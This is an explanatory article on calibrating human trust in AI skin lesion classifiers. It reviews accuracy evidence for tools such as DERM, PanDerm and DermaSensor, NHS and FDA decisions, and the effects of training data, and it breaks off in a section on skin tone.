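# Trust calibration for AI image classifiers in dermatology

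## What does it mean to trust a skin lesion classifier the right amount?

A skin lesion classifier is a computer model that takes an image of a mark on the skin and returns a diagnosis, a list of diagnoses with probabilities, or a score for how likely the mark is to be cancer. Dermatologists, family doctors, hospitals and people at home use these models, mostly to decide whether a lesion needs a closer look. All of the models make mistakes, so users have to decide for each lesion whether to follow the model's advice. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in the model, or use of its advice, matches how well the model performs on the cases at hand.

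### The lesions

A common mole, or nevus, is a cluster of pigment cells called melanocytes. Most adults have between 10 and 40, according to the US National Cancer Institute's *Common Moles, Dysplastic Nevi, and Risk of Melanoma*. Common moles are usually under 5 millimetres wide and even in colour. An atypical mole, or dysplastic nevus, tends to be wider, with mixed colours and an irregular edge. Both kinds rarely turn into cancer, though a person with more than five atypical moles has about ten times the melanoma risk of a person with none.

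A seborrhoeic keratosis is a rough growth that looks stuck onto the skin. It never becomes cancer, and by the age of 70 three-quarters of people have at least one. Its colour ranges from pink to almost black. A very dark one can look like a melanoma, according to the British Association of Dermatologists' patient leaflet *Seborrhoeic keratosis*.

Actinic keratosis, the main precancerous lesion, is a dry, sandpapery patch of sun-damaged skin, usually one to two centimetres across. The UK National Health Service (NHS) page *Actinic keratoses (solar keratoses)* describes the chance of its becoming cancer only as "small". Bowen's disease is a slow-growing, scaly patch of abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the outer layer of the skin. The NHS's *Bowen's disease* calls it a very early form of skin cancer, while Macmillan Cancer Support's *What is Bowen's disease?* notes that some people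 call it precancerous. Macmillan estimates that 3 in 100 cases progress to invasive cancer, and the NHS estimates that 1 in 30 to 1 in 20 untreated cases do. Anyone who scores a classifier on how well it separates precancer from cancer must first decide which of the two Bowen's disease counts as.

The two common skin cancers, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, arise from keratinocytes, the cells that make up most of the skin's surface layer. Basal cell carcinoma usually stays where it started but can destroy the tissue around it. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that squamous cell carcinoma develops along a continuum that begins with actinic keratosis, and that a minority of the invasive tumours come back or spread. Melanoma, a cancer of the melanocytes, makes up only about 1% of US skin cancer cases but is the most likely to kill.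 It can grow out of a mole, but more often appears on skin that looked normal.

### From the naked eye to the microscope

Diagnosis starts with a visual examination, and the usual checklist for melanoma is ABCDE: asymmetry, an irregular border, uneven colour, a large or growing diameter, and evolution over weeks or months. A clinician with the right equipment then uses dermoscopy, examining the lesion through a lit magnifying lens that reduces surface glare and shows the colours and structures underneath.

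Dermoscopy helps doctors find considerably more melanomas. Cochrane's *How accurate is dermoscopy compared to visual inspection of the skin*, a summary of 104 studies, gives an example of 1,000 suspicious lesions, of which 120 are melanomas. If both methods led to the same 176 false alarms, doctors would find 91 of the melanomas with the naked eye and 110 with dermoscopy. Accuracy also depends heavily on who examines the lesion. Pham and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis in which experienced dermatologists with dermoscopy caught 85.7% of melanomas and correctly cleared 81.3% of other lesions. Inexperienced dermatologists caught 78.0% and cleared 69.5%, while primary care physicians caught 49.5% and cleared 91.3%.

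Only a biopsy can confirm the diagnosis. A doctor removes some or all of the lesion, and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. The pathologist's diagnosis is the usual reference standard against which researchers score both doctors and classifiers. Doctors usually don't remove lesions that look harmless, so researchers often have to rely on follow-up over time or on expert opinion for those lesions. Cochrane considers expert opinion unlikely to be reliable.

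### What a classifier does, and for whom

Most classifiers are neural networks trained on large sets of labelled images to associate visual patterns with diagnoses. DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, sorts a dermoscopic image into one of seven classes: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, Bowen's disease (under the name intra-epidermal carcinoma), actinic keratosis, atypical nevus, or benign. If a lesion has features of two classes, DERM returns the more serious one. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed members of the public a tool that gives a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score for how closely the image resembles the training data, and a map of the pixels that most influenced the result. One of their examples has a melanoma score of 98 and a reliability score of 11. Deciding how much to trust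 the first score, given the second, is an example of the trust calibration problem.

Classifiers have four main uses, and they differ in who is there to catch a mistake.

A specialist can treat the output as one more opinion. Moleanalyzer pro, for example, gives information on pigmented lesions to help dermatologists decide whether to do a biopsy. The dermatologist can also examine the patient in person and compare the tool's output with their own expert judgment.

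A family doctor has less expertise than a dermatologist to weigh against the classifier's output, and faces a different decision, usually whether to refer the patient. *Artificial intelligence and skin cancer* (Wei, Tada and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on cases that primary care had sent to remote dermatologists. The model covers 26 common skin conditions and gives its three most likely diagnoses. When all three call for the same treatment, the patient can start it while waiting for the specialist.

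In hospital triage, the classifier may act alone. NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, describes in *The technologies* how DERM works after an urgent referral for suspected skin cancer. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens. If DERM labels it precancer or cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely. If DERM labels it benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with written results and advice on what to watch for, and no dermatologist has to see them. NHS England wants patients to know this, and its *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends that clinics obtain informed consent before DERM analyses the images. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that all 18 hospital organisations in the NHS's South East region are adopting the system from autumn 2026, which extends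 it to another 9 million people.

Consumer apps such as SkinVision show the output directly to the person with the lesion, who usually has neither a dermatoscope nor any training.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier performs exactly as well as dermoscopy does in Cochrane's example. Its results, scaled down to 100 lesions and rounded, look like this.

| | Melanoma | Not melanoma | Total |
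|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 11 | 18 | 29 |
| Cleared | 1 | 70 | 71 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the tool flags (11 of 12, or 92%). Specificity is the share of other lesions that it clears (70 of 88, or 80%). Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the tool flags a lesion. Lowering the threshold moves lesions from the second row to the first, so the tool catches more melanomas but also raises more false alarms.

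Someone with a result needs to know how likely it is to be right. The positive predictive value is the chance that a flagged lesion is a melanoma, in this example 11 of 29, or 38%. The negative predictive value is the chance that a cleared lesion is harmless, in this example 70 of 71, or 99%. The same tool therefore deserves different amounts of trust depending on which answer it gives. A flag is wrong more often than right, but it is still worth acting on because a missed melanoma does far more harm than an unnecessary appointment.

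Predictive values also change with the mix of lesions. Twelve melanomas in 100 lesions is typical of a referral clinic. If the same classifier, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used in a group where only 1 lesion in 100 is a melanoma, only about 1 in 23 of the lesions it flags is a melanoma. The negative predictive value rises to 99.9%, but a tool that cleared every lesion without examining it would score 99%.

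### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from work on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that "an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a human or a machine.

Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See place trust in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to actions, but workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own judgement also affect what people do. A family doctor with a full waiting room may follow a classifier she doesn't fully trust. A dermatologist may trust one but never use it because taking the photographs is a nuisance. Researchers therefore usually measure trust by questionnaire, and reliance by whether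 and how much people change their answer after seeing the classifier's advice.

A classifier's trustworthiness is how competent and dependable it is, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Probability calibration, which is how well its stated percentages match how often it is right, is also a property of the classifier rather than of its users.

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Lee and See give examples of both from other industries. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The tendency to over-rely is called automation bias, and Ventura and colleagues describe two kinds of error it produces. In dermatology,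 a doctor who cuts out a harmless mole because the tool flagged it commits an error of commission, while one who overlooks a melanoma because the tool didn't flag it commits an error of omission.

Besides the right overall level of trust, Lee and See call for resolution, meaning that trust should change by a good amount when capability does, and specificity, meaning that trust should attach to particular functions and moments rather than to the system as a whole. A user might reasonably trust a classifier more on moles than on scaly patches, or more on sharp photographs than on blurred ones. Institutions can also vary their trust by case. NICE's *Recommendations* allow the NHS to use DERM for three years while more evidence comes in, but require a health professional to review the case when the patient has black or brown skin, because most of the evidence concerns white skin.

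### One lesion, two users

Suppose a phone app classifies a dark, rough patch on a 70-year-old man's back as benign, and 99 of every 100 similar patches it labels benign are harmless. The man trusts the app too much if he then stops checking the patch, since the British Association of Dermatologists advises having a doctor look at any brown or black lesion that changes. Some weeks later, his dermatologist runs the same app and gets the same result. She is unsure whether to remove the patch, so the result should persuade her to leave it alone. But she trusts these tools too little to give them any weight, so she removes it, and the pathologist finds a seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign growth.

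The patient trusted the tool too much, since he treated its result for one photograph as if it would hold on every later day. His doctor trusted it too little, which left him with a scar. The pathology report doesn't reveal his mistake, because the tool was right this time. If the patch had been a melanoma, the doctor's habit of ignoring the tool might have saved his life, but her trust would have been no better calibrated. Calibration has to be judged across many cases.

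The right amount of reliance also depends on how well the user would do without the tool. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports a study in which a recent AI model did better than less experienced clinicians and worse than experts. If all of them had always adopted the model's answer, the less experienced clinicians would have done better and the experts would have done worse.

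### Why more trust is not the aim

Much of the research on AI explanations asks whether they raise trust. Ventura and colleagues object that higher trust is not desirable in itself, and the table shows why. A user who follows the classifier in the table on every lesion is exactly as accurate as the classifier, with 1 missed melanoma and 18 false alarms per 100 lesions. To do better than both the classifier and an unaided user, the user must accept its right answers more readily than its wrong ones. In a study of dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper (2025) treats reliance as appropriate when users can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference, with separate scores for accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice. However, Jonker and Tielman note in a review of work on appropriate trust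 in AI that the field has no single definition of it.

Some users may be unable to tell the tool's errors from its successes, which is awkward for this view. If the tool is also more accurate than they are, they do best by following it every time, so an observer couldn't distinguish their calibrated reliance from blind reliance. A health service that uses automated discharge takes a similar gamble, but does so in advance for thousands of patients.

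A single overall trust rating cannot show whether a doctor trusts a classifier the right amount. Two doctors might both rate their trust at 4 out of 5, but one accepts the classifier's answers on moles, where it is strong, and double-checks them on scaly patches, where it is weak, while the other does the reverse. A rating of 4 out of 5 also doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy, so it cannot show whether a doctor's trust is too high or too low.

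Ventura and colleagues tried to address this by asking 418 people in the UK for three ratings after each of 15 lesions, then comparing the ratings with how the tool had performed on the lesions each person saw. This is a clear improvement, but participants struggled to distinguish their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or likely accuracy, so the three ratings may largely reflect one general impression. The ratings also measure attitudes, and only a record of decisions would show whether people followed predictions they had rated low.

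## How accurate are the tools on the patients that clinics actually see?

An observer can't tell whether a doctor trusts a classifier too much without knowing how often the classifier is right on that doctor's patients. Published accuracy figures often come from other patients, because many studies tested classifiers on curated collections of old images, while clinics also see scaly patches, rare tumours and blurred photographs. The figure also has to measure the performance that matters for the tool's use. A tool used to decide who can go home must miss very few cancers, but distinguishing one cancer from another matters much less.

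Prospective studies come closer to practice because they test classifiers and doctors on live patients. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 of them, with more than 2,500 patients. Dermatologists caught 78.6% of melanomas and correctly cleared 75.2% of other lesions, while classifiers working alone caught 80.9% and cleared 75.6%. The 95% confidence interval around the classifiers' 80.9% runs from 63.6% to 94.5%, which is too wide to show whether they catch more or fewer melanomas than dermatologists. Most of the studies also included only lesions that a doctor already suspected of being melanoma.

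### A test with awkward cases

Luc Thomas, a dermatologist in Lyon, says in HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that his students often ask whether they still need to learn dermoscopy now that AI can do it. Thomas thought earlier contests between doctors and AI were unfair to the doctors because the cases didn't resemble a real consultation. So he, Julien Anriot and colleagues gave the AI a test they had written years before for doctors learning dermoscopy. *JAMA Dermatology* published the results in June 2026.

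The test has 1,117 cases. According to LaGrego, each includes the patient's details, the history of the lesion, at least one ordinary photograph and one dermoscopic image. The researchers deliberately included rare and difficult lesions and kept images of uneven quality. Between March 2023 and August 2025, 652 physicians completed 1,092 rounds of the test, sorting lesions into nine diagnostic categories.

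The researchers tested an older neural network and two versions of PanDerm, a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks). PanDerm was trained on two million images. One version received only the dermoscopic image, and the other also received the ordinary photographs and the patient's details.

| | Correct diagnosis among nine categories |
|---|---|
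| Physicians with over 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| Physicians with under 3 years' experience | 68.2% |
| PanDerm with photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with under 1 year's experience | 59.1% |
| Older neural network | 56.7% |

The 68.2% figure comes from *Experienced Physicians Outperform AI Model in Skin Lesion Diagnoses* (Smith, 2026). It presumably covers physicians with one to three years' experience, since it wouldn't fit with the other averages if it included beginners. When given only images, PanDerm roughly matched physicians with three to ten years' experience. It did worse when given extra information, probably because the test photographs were taken from further away than its training photographs.

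The ranking changed when the researchers asked only whether each lesion was benign or malignant. The image-only PanDerm correctly identified 94% of benign lesions as benign, against 65% for the physicians. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82 against their 0.65. These figures imply that PanDerm caught only about 70% of the cancers and the average physician about 65%. However, *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that the most experienced physicians had the highest sensitivity of all.

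At the threshold the researchers used, PanDerm would be a poor tool for deciding which patients to send home, since it would miss about three in ten cancers. A lower threshold might catch many of those. PanDerm's area under the curve was 0.91, which means it scores a randomly chosen malignant lesion higher than a randomly chosen benign one 91% of the time.

These percentages don't carry over directly to an ordinary clinic, which sees more routine lesions than this test included. The readers were mostly French, and few of the patients had dark skin. The physicians also worked from images, so they couldn't feel a lesion or compare it with the patient's other moles. Experts might therefore lead by more than two points when they examine patients in person.

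### How DERM sends a patient home

DERM, the Skin Analytics classifier that some NHS hospitals allow to discharge patients, does the gatekeeping job. It works in a setting where cancer is uncommon. According to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be cancer. A patient goes through these steps:

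1. A family doctor examines the lesion and refers the patient to the urgent pathway, where the hospital should confirm or rule out cancer within 28 days.
2. Staff check that DERM can assess the lesion. It can't assess lesions on palms, soles or nails, or ones that hair obscures. About a quarter of lesions on the pathway are ineligible, and dermatologists assess those remotely or in person.
3. A trained healthcare assistant, nurse or photographer takes the dermoscopic images and uploads them.
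4. DERM returns one of its seven labels. Its algorithm is fixed, so it doesn't learn from the cases it sees.
5. If the label is precancer or cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. If the label is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway, either straight away or after a health professional has checked the images. NICE calls that check a second read.

Hospitals differ in how they handle discharge. DERM's three-year rollout to the 18 trusts (NHS hospital organisations) in South East England began in October 2026 and uses automated discharge. Stanciuc reports that 25 trusts in England already used DERM. Skin Analytics expects the South East trusts to discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first appointment, and estimates that this would free 13,500 consultant hours a year.

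In the company's own monitoring data, DERM had a sensitivity of about 98% and a negative predictive value of 99.5%. By the company's count, which Stanciuc also reports, DERM has found over 25,000 cancers in over 250,000 patients, or about one for every ten patients. At these rates, about 100 of every 1,000 patients would have cancer, and DERM would miss 2 of them. If those 2 make up 0.5% of the patients it clears for discharge, it clears about 400. One discharged patient in 200 would then have cancer, compared with one in ten if patients were discharged at random.

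Dermatologists miss cancers too. Stanciuc cites a 2024 white paper that the consultancy Edge Health wrote for an NHS England programme. In that paper, dermatologists were right 98.9% of the time when they ruled out melanoma face to face, and DERM was right 99.8% of the time when it ruled out melanoma at a similar rate of disease.

### Good at flagging, poor at naming

Results were less favourable at a hospital dermatology department in North West England. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed there, over three months from November 2024. Of the lesions DERM labelled, 353 had biopsy results. Among these, DERM flagged 95.3% of the cancers, while the dermatologists named cancer as their first diagnosis in 88.5%. DERM cleared only 21% of the harmless lesions,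 compared with 61% for the dermatologists.

The researchers then compared exact diagnoses on 318 biopsied lesions that had gone straight from DERM to a dermatologist's clinic. DERM gave the same diagnosis as the pathologist in 28.6% of cases, the dermatologists did in 61.6%, and the referring family doctors did in 22.5%. When the researchers also gave credit for the right family of lesion, such as "melanoma" for what turned out to be a harmless mole, DERM reached 51.6% and the dermatologists 75.5%.

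These figures describe only the lesions that a dermatologist thought worth a biopsy. Harmless lesions that the dermatologist recognised without one were not counted, so the 21% understates how often DERM clears harmless lesions in general. In the studies that NICE reviewed, DERM's specificity ranged from 45% to 73%. The 95.3% may be too high for a similar reason, since a cancer that both DERM and the human reviewer cleared would not be counted. The comparison also understates how well the dermatologists did, because they sent all these lesions for biopsy, so a cancer that wasn't their first guess still reached the pathologist.

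DERM names lesions badly partly because its makers designed it to choose the more serious label when in doubt. Earnshaw and colleagues give the example of a lesion that is 95% likely to be a harmless mole and 5% likely to be a melanoma. If DERM calls every such lesion a melanoma, it gets the name wrong 19 times in 20, but a dermatologist sees the one melanoma. A basal cell carcinoma that DERM calls a squamous cell carcinoma also counts as a naming error, but the patient still gets an appointment, because the important distinction for triage is between benign lesions and all others.

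A wrong specific diagnosis from DERM can still do harm later, because the dermatologist sees it in the patient's record. Earnshaw and colleagues suggest showing only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign", so that the error doesn't sway the doctor. Until that changes, a dermatologist has good reason to take a flag seriously but give very little weight to the specific diagnosis.

Safety also depends on how each hospital handles the middle category, actinic keratosis. Three of the lesions that DERM gave this label were cancers, including one invasive melanoma. These patients reached a clinic because this hospital saw everyone with that label. A hospital that gave actinic keratosis low priority might have found the melanoma much later.

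### Who would notice a missed cancer?

The department that Earnshaw and colleagues studied didn't let DERM discharge patients on its own. Dermatologists remotely reviewed 519 of the lesions, including 208 whose images DERM couldn't analyse. Of the other 311, they discharged 231 and sent 80 to a clinic, where 35 had biopsies. Four of those lesions were cancers that DERM had labelled benign: three basal cell carcinomas and one squamous cell carcinoma.

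If DERM labelled all 311 lesions benign, it missed one cancer for every 78, compared with the one in 200 that the company's figures imply. Four cancers are too few to show that those figures are wrong. But the 231 discharged lesions were not biopsied, so the true number of misses could be higher.

With automated discharge, no one takes a second look at the result, and hospitals lose the evidence that a second look produced. Skin Analytics offers a discount to hospitals that share biopsy results, but a patient who goes home with a benign label has no biopsy to share. A missed cancer is discovered only if the patient notices a change and goes back to the family doctor, who makes a new referral. Someone then has to connect the new diagnosis with the old DERM result. All this can take years for a basal cell carcinoma, which can grow slowly. NICE asks people to report such problems to the Yellow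 Card scheme, the UK's system for reporting harm from medicines and devices.

Lay members of NICE's committee worried that patients cleared by an AI might not believe the result and would return to their family doctor. Patients who trust the result completely are likely to be the last to come back. The extra visits from those who distrust it take time, but they would let doctors catch some of DERM's mistakes.

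A health service could measure the miss rate directly by sending a random sample of DERM's discharges to a dermatologist. At the company's claimed rate, 2,000 discharges would contain about 10 cancers. If DERM were right about only 98% of discharges, they would contain about 40, so even an imperfect check should distinguish the two rates. Matching discharged patients with later cancer registrations would be cheaper but slower.

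### What NICE concluded

NICE had more data than the Earnshaw study provides, though much of it came from Skin Analytics, the company that makes DERM. The company supplied records of 85,955 lesions from NHS services, on which DERM's sensitivity was 97% for all skin cancers and 95% for melanoma. Only 27,747 of those lesions had both a known outcome and an assessment by a recent version of DERM.

Two studies compared DERM with dermatologists. In the first, DERM caught 94.0% of cancers and dermatologists who assessed images remotely caught 97.0%. DERM and the dermatologists cleared similar shares of harmless lesions. In the second, DERM caught 96.0% of cancers and dermatologists who saw the patients in person caught 93.8%, but DERM cleared only 45.0% of harmless lesions, while the dermatologists cleared 77.4%. A single dermatologist supplied the reference diagnosis for lesions that were not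 biopsied.

The committee found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists. This does not show that the two are equally sensitive, because neither study tested for equivalence and the confidence interval around the 94.0% extends down to 84.7%. NICE also heard that a second read could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. However, second readers at two trusts overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed, which would use up much of the time the tool is supposed to save.

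The savings were uncertain in any case. Automated DERM might halve the number of urgent cases that dermatologists see, but some of the patients it diverts have other skin conditions that still need treatment and would join the non-urgent queue instead.

NICE's committee did not at first recommend DERM for NHS use. After challenges, a review panel found that the committee hadn't followed NICE's framework for early assessments, which weighs likely benefits against risks that a service can manage while it collects data. NICE then changed its recommendation to the current one, which allows conditional use for three years. The panel applied a different standard to the same evidence, so NICE's approval shouldn't by itself raise a doctor's estimate of DERM's accuracy.

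In March 2026 NICE also relaxed what it expects to learn by the end of the three years. Its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* moved the comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of remote dermatologists from "essential" evidence to evidence that only supports a decision. Data on workload and referrals remain essential. NICE still wants accuracy data and records of cases where DERM and current practice disagree, but it could now recommend routine use without good evidence on how DERM's accuracy compares. Individual hospitals don't have to take part in the data collection, according to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*.

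In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced the certification of DERM Zero, which makes autonomous assessments from a standard smartphone. The evidence above comes from dermoscopic images, which trained staff took with a special lens. If DERM Zero does not use this lens, its accuracy needs separate testing.

### DermaSensor and American family doctors

In January 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised DermaSensor, a device for family doctors, but only as an aid to their own judgement. The doctor places a probe on a lesion that already looks suspicious. The probe shines white light into the skin and measures the light that scatters back. An algorithm then classifies this measurement, rather than a photograph, as "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". An "Investigate Further" result comes with a score from 1 to 10 for how closely the signal resembles that of a malignant lesion.

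*DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc. · QZS · Jan 12, 2024 · General, Plastic Surgery*, an entry in Innolitics' device database, reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence on DermaSensor. The summary describes a study with a large advantage over the DERM data, because doctors biopsied every lesion, including those the device had cleared. Thirty primary care doctors in the US and Australia enrolled 1,005 patients with 1,579 lesions, of which 224 were cancers or highly atypical moles. DermaSensor flagged 95.5% of the 224, while the doctors on their own caught 83.0%. But the device correctly cleared only 20.7% of the harmless lesions, while the doctors cleared 54.2%.

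DermaSensor flagged 1,288 of the 1,579 lesions, and about one in six of those was high-risk. It labeled the other 291 "Monitor", though 10 of them were high-risk. It did worst on melanoma, the most dangerous of the cancers, flagging 24 of 29. Its advantage over the doctors comes partly, but not entirely, from flagging so many lesions. The FDA summary estimates that doctors cautious enough to match its sensitivity would have cleared only 9.0% of harmless lesions.

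Doctors lose most of the useful information if they treat every "Investigate Further" result as equally alarming, because the risk varies widely with the score. Of the lesions that scored 10, 61% were high-risk, compared with about 5% of those that scored 1 or 2, which is barely more than the 3.4% among lesions marked "Monitor".

The scores are unstable. In a repeatability study of 64 lesions, positive results agreed between scans 94.8% of the time, but negative results only 46.0%. For scores from 1 to 8, a second scan gave the same score less than 37.5% of the time. A single "Monitor" result is therefore weak reassurance, because the next scan may well give the opposite result.

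The FDA also considered how doctors use DermaSensor's output. In one study, 108 primary care doctors judged images of 50 lesions with and without it. With the output, they referred 91.4% of the cancers, compared with 82.0% without it, but the share of harmless lesions they correctly chose not to refer fell from 44.2% to 32.4%. In another study, the output led doctors to switch 248 times from not referring a cancer to referring it, and 49 times from referring a cancer to not referring it.

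Dermatology Times reports a study of 178 lesions in rural primary care in which DermaSensor caught 90% of cancers, compared with 40% for the clinicians' usual care. Its specificity was 60.7%, about three times that in the larger study, possibly because the rural lesions were less suspicious overall. Either study alone would give a doctor a poor idea of how many false alarms to expect.

*Learnings from the First AI-enabled Skin Cancer Device* describes two similar devices for specialists. MelaFind had a specificity of 10%, which led to unnecessary biopsies and contributed to its withdrawal from sale. Nevisense, which measures how skin conducts electricity, has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 34%. Under a 2026 order in the Federal Register, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices*, new devices of this kind no longer need the FDA's most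 demanding form of approval. They must generally show a sensitivity above 90% for the lesions most likely to spread, and their makers must monitor them after launch unless the FDA waives the requirement.

Most of the FDA's outside advisers had wanted more evidence from real-world use first. The FDA disagreed, partly because these devices only assist a doctor. It said standalone use would carry greater risks.

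## How does training data decide where a classifier can be trusted?

A classifier's accuracy can vary widely between groups of patients because the classifier learns only from its training images. The patterns it learned may indicate something different on darker skin, in photos from another camera, or in a disease missing from the training set. A user who knows what the training set contained can therefore predict some of the mistakes.

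### Diseases outside the list

Much of the research uses HAM10000, a public set of 10,015 dermoscopic images of pigmented lesions from the Medical University of Vienna. Its seven categories are very unequal in size. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* lists 6,705 images of moles and 1,113 of melanomas, but only 327 in the category that holds actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease, and 115 of dermatofibromas, which are harmless firm bumps.

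A standard classifier trained on HAM10000 returns seven probabilities that add up to 100%. It has no option for "something else", so if someone photographs a patch of eczema, the seven probabilities still add up to 100% and the classifier returns whichever answer has the highest. Researchers call such a picture an out-of-distribution image, meaning that images of its kind were absent or rare in the training data.

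The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs the largest public archive of dermoscopic images, held a competition in 2019 that tested how classifiers handle conditions missing from their training data. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) describes how 64 teams trained algorithms on 25,331 images from Vienna and Barcelona, in eight categories. The 8,238 test images also included scars, rashes, infections and other conditions that were not in the training images. The organisers told the teams to expect this ninth category and asked them to flag it.

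Almost none of the algorithms could recognise the unfamiliar images that made up the ninth category. The winning team had collected extra pictures of warts, cysts and healthy skin for this purpose, but its algorithm still recognised only 1.6% of the unfamiliar images. The top 25 algorithms labelled 47.1% of them as cancer, usually basal cell carcinoma. They gave that label to 44% of scars and 36% of inflammatory rashes, probably because basal cell carcinomas are also pink. Dermatologists struggled with the ninth category too, but they identified 26% of it, compared with an average of 6% for the algorithms.

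These algorithms are now seven years old, but the blind spot can persist in newer results. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* reports a recent model's performance on the 6,191 images left in the same test set after the model's developers removed the unfamiliar ones. The score therefore doesn't reflect how the model handles conditions outside its training categories, such as eczema. The competition's unfamiliar images were mostly benign, so even the full test set can't show how often a rare cancer from outside those categories would receive a harmless label, which is the more dangerous mistake.

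Adding the missing diseases to the list of answers may not be enough. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) froze a network trained on the HAM10000 and ISIC 2019 images, so that it kept extracting the same visual features, and trained only a simple final step to sort those features into new categories. Balanced accuracy was 62% on familiar lesions. On SCIN, a collection of mostly rashes, infections and other conditions that aren't tumours, it was 21% across seven broad categories, compared with 14% for guessing.

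The frozen features contained little that could separate one rash from another. Two models with broader training in dermatology reached 36% and 34% on the same task, and a model trained only on everyday photographs reached 31%. In learning to tell melanomas from moles, the network seems to have discarded details needed to tell eczema from ringworm. However, it had learned from dermoscopic images and SCIN consists of ordinary photographs, so the change of camera may account for part of the fall.

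Newer models are trained on much broader image collections. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes PanDerm, the model that experienced physicians narrowly beat in the French dermoscopy test. Its training images came from 11 institutions and included ordinary photographs, whole-body photographs and microscope slides as well as dermoscopy. The developers tested it on as many as 74 skin conditions, and its lead over other models grew with the number of conditions. Broad training leaves fewer images that are unfamiliar to the model. But once developers adapt such a model to a fixed list of diagnoses, it again returns an answer from that list, unless they add a separate check like the reliability score in the tool that Ventura and colleagues tested.

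### How a lesion gets into the collection

Because doctors mostly biopsy lesions that worry them, collections that rely on biopsies contain too many cancers, and their harmless lesions are mostly ones that looked suspicious. HAM10000 has one melanoma for every six moles, a far higher proportion than family doctors see. It also includes lesions that were not biopsied, whose diagnoses were confirmed by follow-up, expert agreement or microscopy of living skin.

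Mixing sources in this way creates another problem, because each source has its own typical lesions. Part of the ISIC 2019 test set came from MoleMax, a camera system for monitoring moles. The top 25 algorithms correctly identified 99.0% of the moles from this source but none of the melanomas. On images from another source, they caught 75.0% of melanomas. Combalia and colleagues think the different mixes of moles and melanomas explain the difference. MoleMax presumably supplied very few melanomas, so the melanoma result is a rough estimate. Even so, a doctor who relied on the 99.0% figure would have trusted the algorithms most on MoleMax images, where they missed every melanoma.

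Classifiers also learn less about the unusual members of a category, because typical ones outnumber them in the training data. The algorithms recognised 71% of melanomas that contained brown pigment but only 46% of those without it. For moles, the figures were 83% and 35%. The algorithms labelled about a quarter of the unpigmented moles and melanomas as basal cell carcinoma, so those patients would still have received an appointment, though perhaps a less urgent one.

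Accuracy also varied widely between clinics. The best algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on images from Vienna and 58.8% on images from Barcelona, which the organisers had chosen to be closer to everyday practice. The median algorithm scored 68% on Vienna's images and 42% on Barcelona's, or 49% on Barcelona's when unfamiliar diseases were excluded. Most of the drop therefore came from less tidy images of diseases that the algorithms had trained on.

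Patients' own photographs are even less standardized. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues tested a seven-category network on pictures that 93 high-risk patients had taken of their own suspicious lesions. It named the correct diagnosis in 53.9% of them, compared with 76.2% of curated images. It still flagged 95.2% of the patients with skin cancer, at a specificity of 59.2%. As with DERM, the ability to flag cancer was less affected than the ability to name the diagnosis. But the sample contained few cancers and no melanomas, so the result is weak evidence that the network could safely triage patients.

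### Skin tone

Researchers usually record skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very pale) to type VI (very dark). The scale measures how skin reacts to sunlight, so it is only a rough guide to colour. Most public collections contain few images of types V and VI, and until 2022 no public test set included images of biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin.

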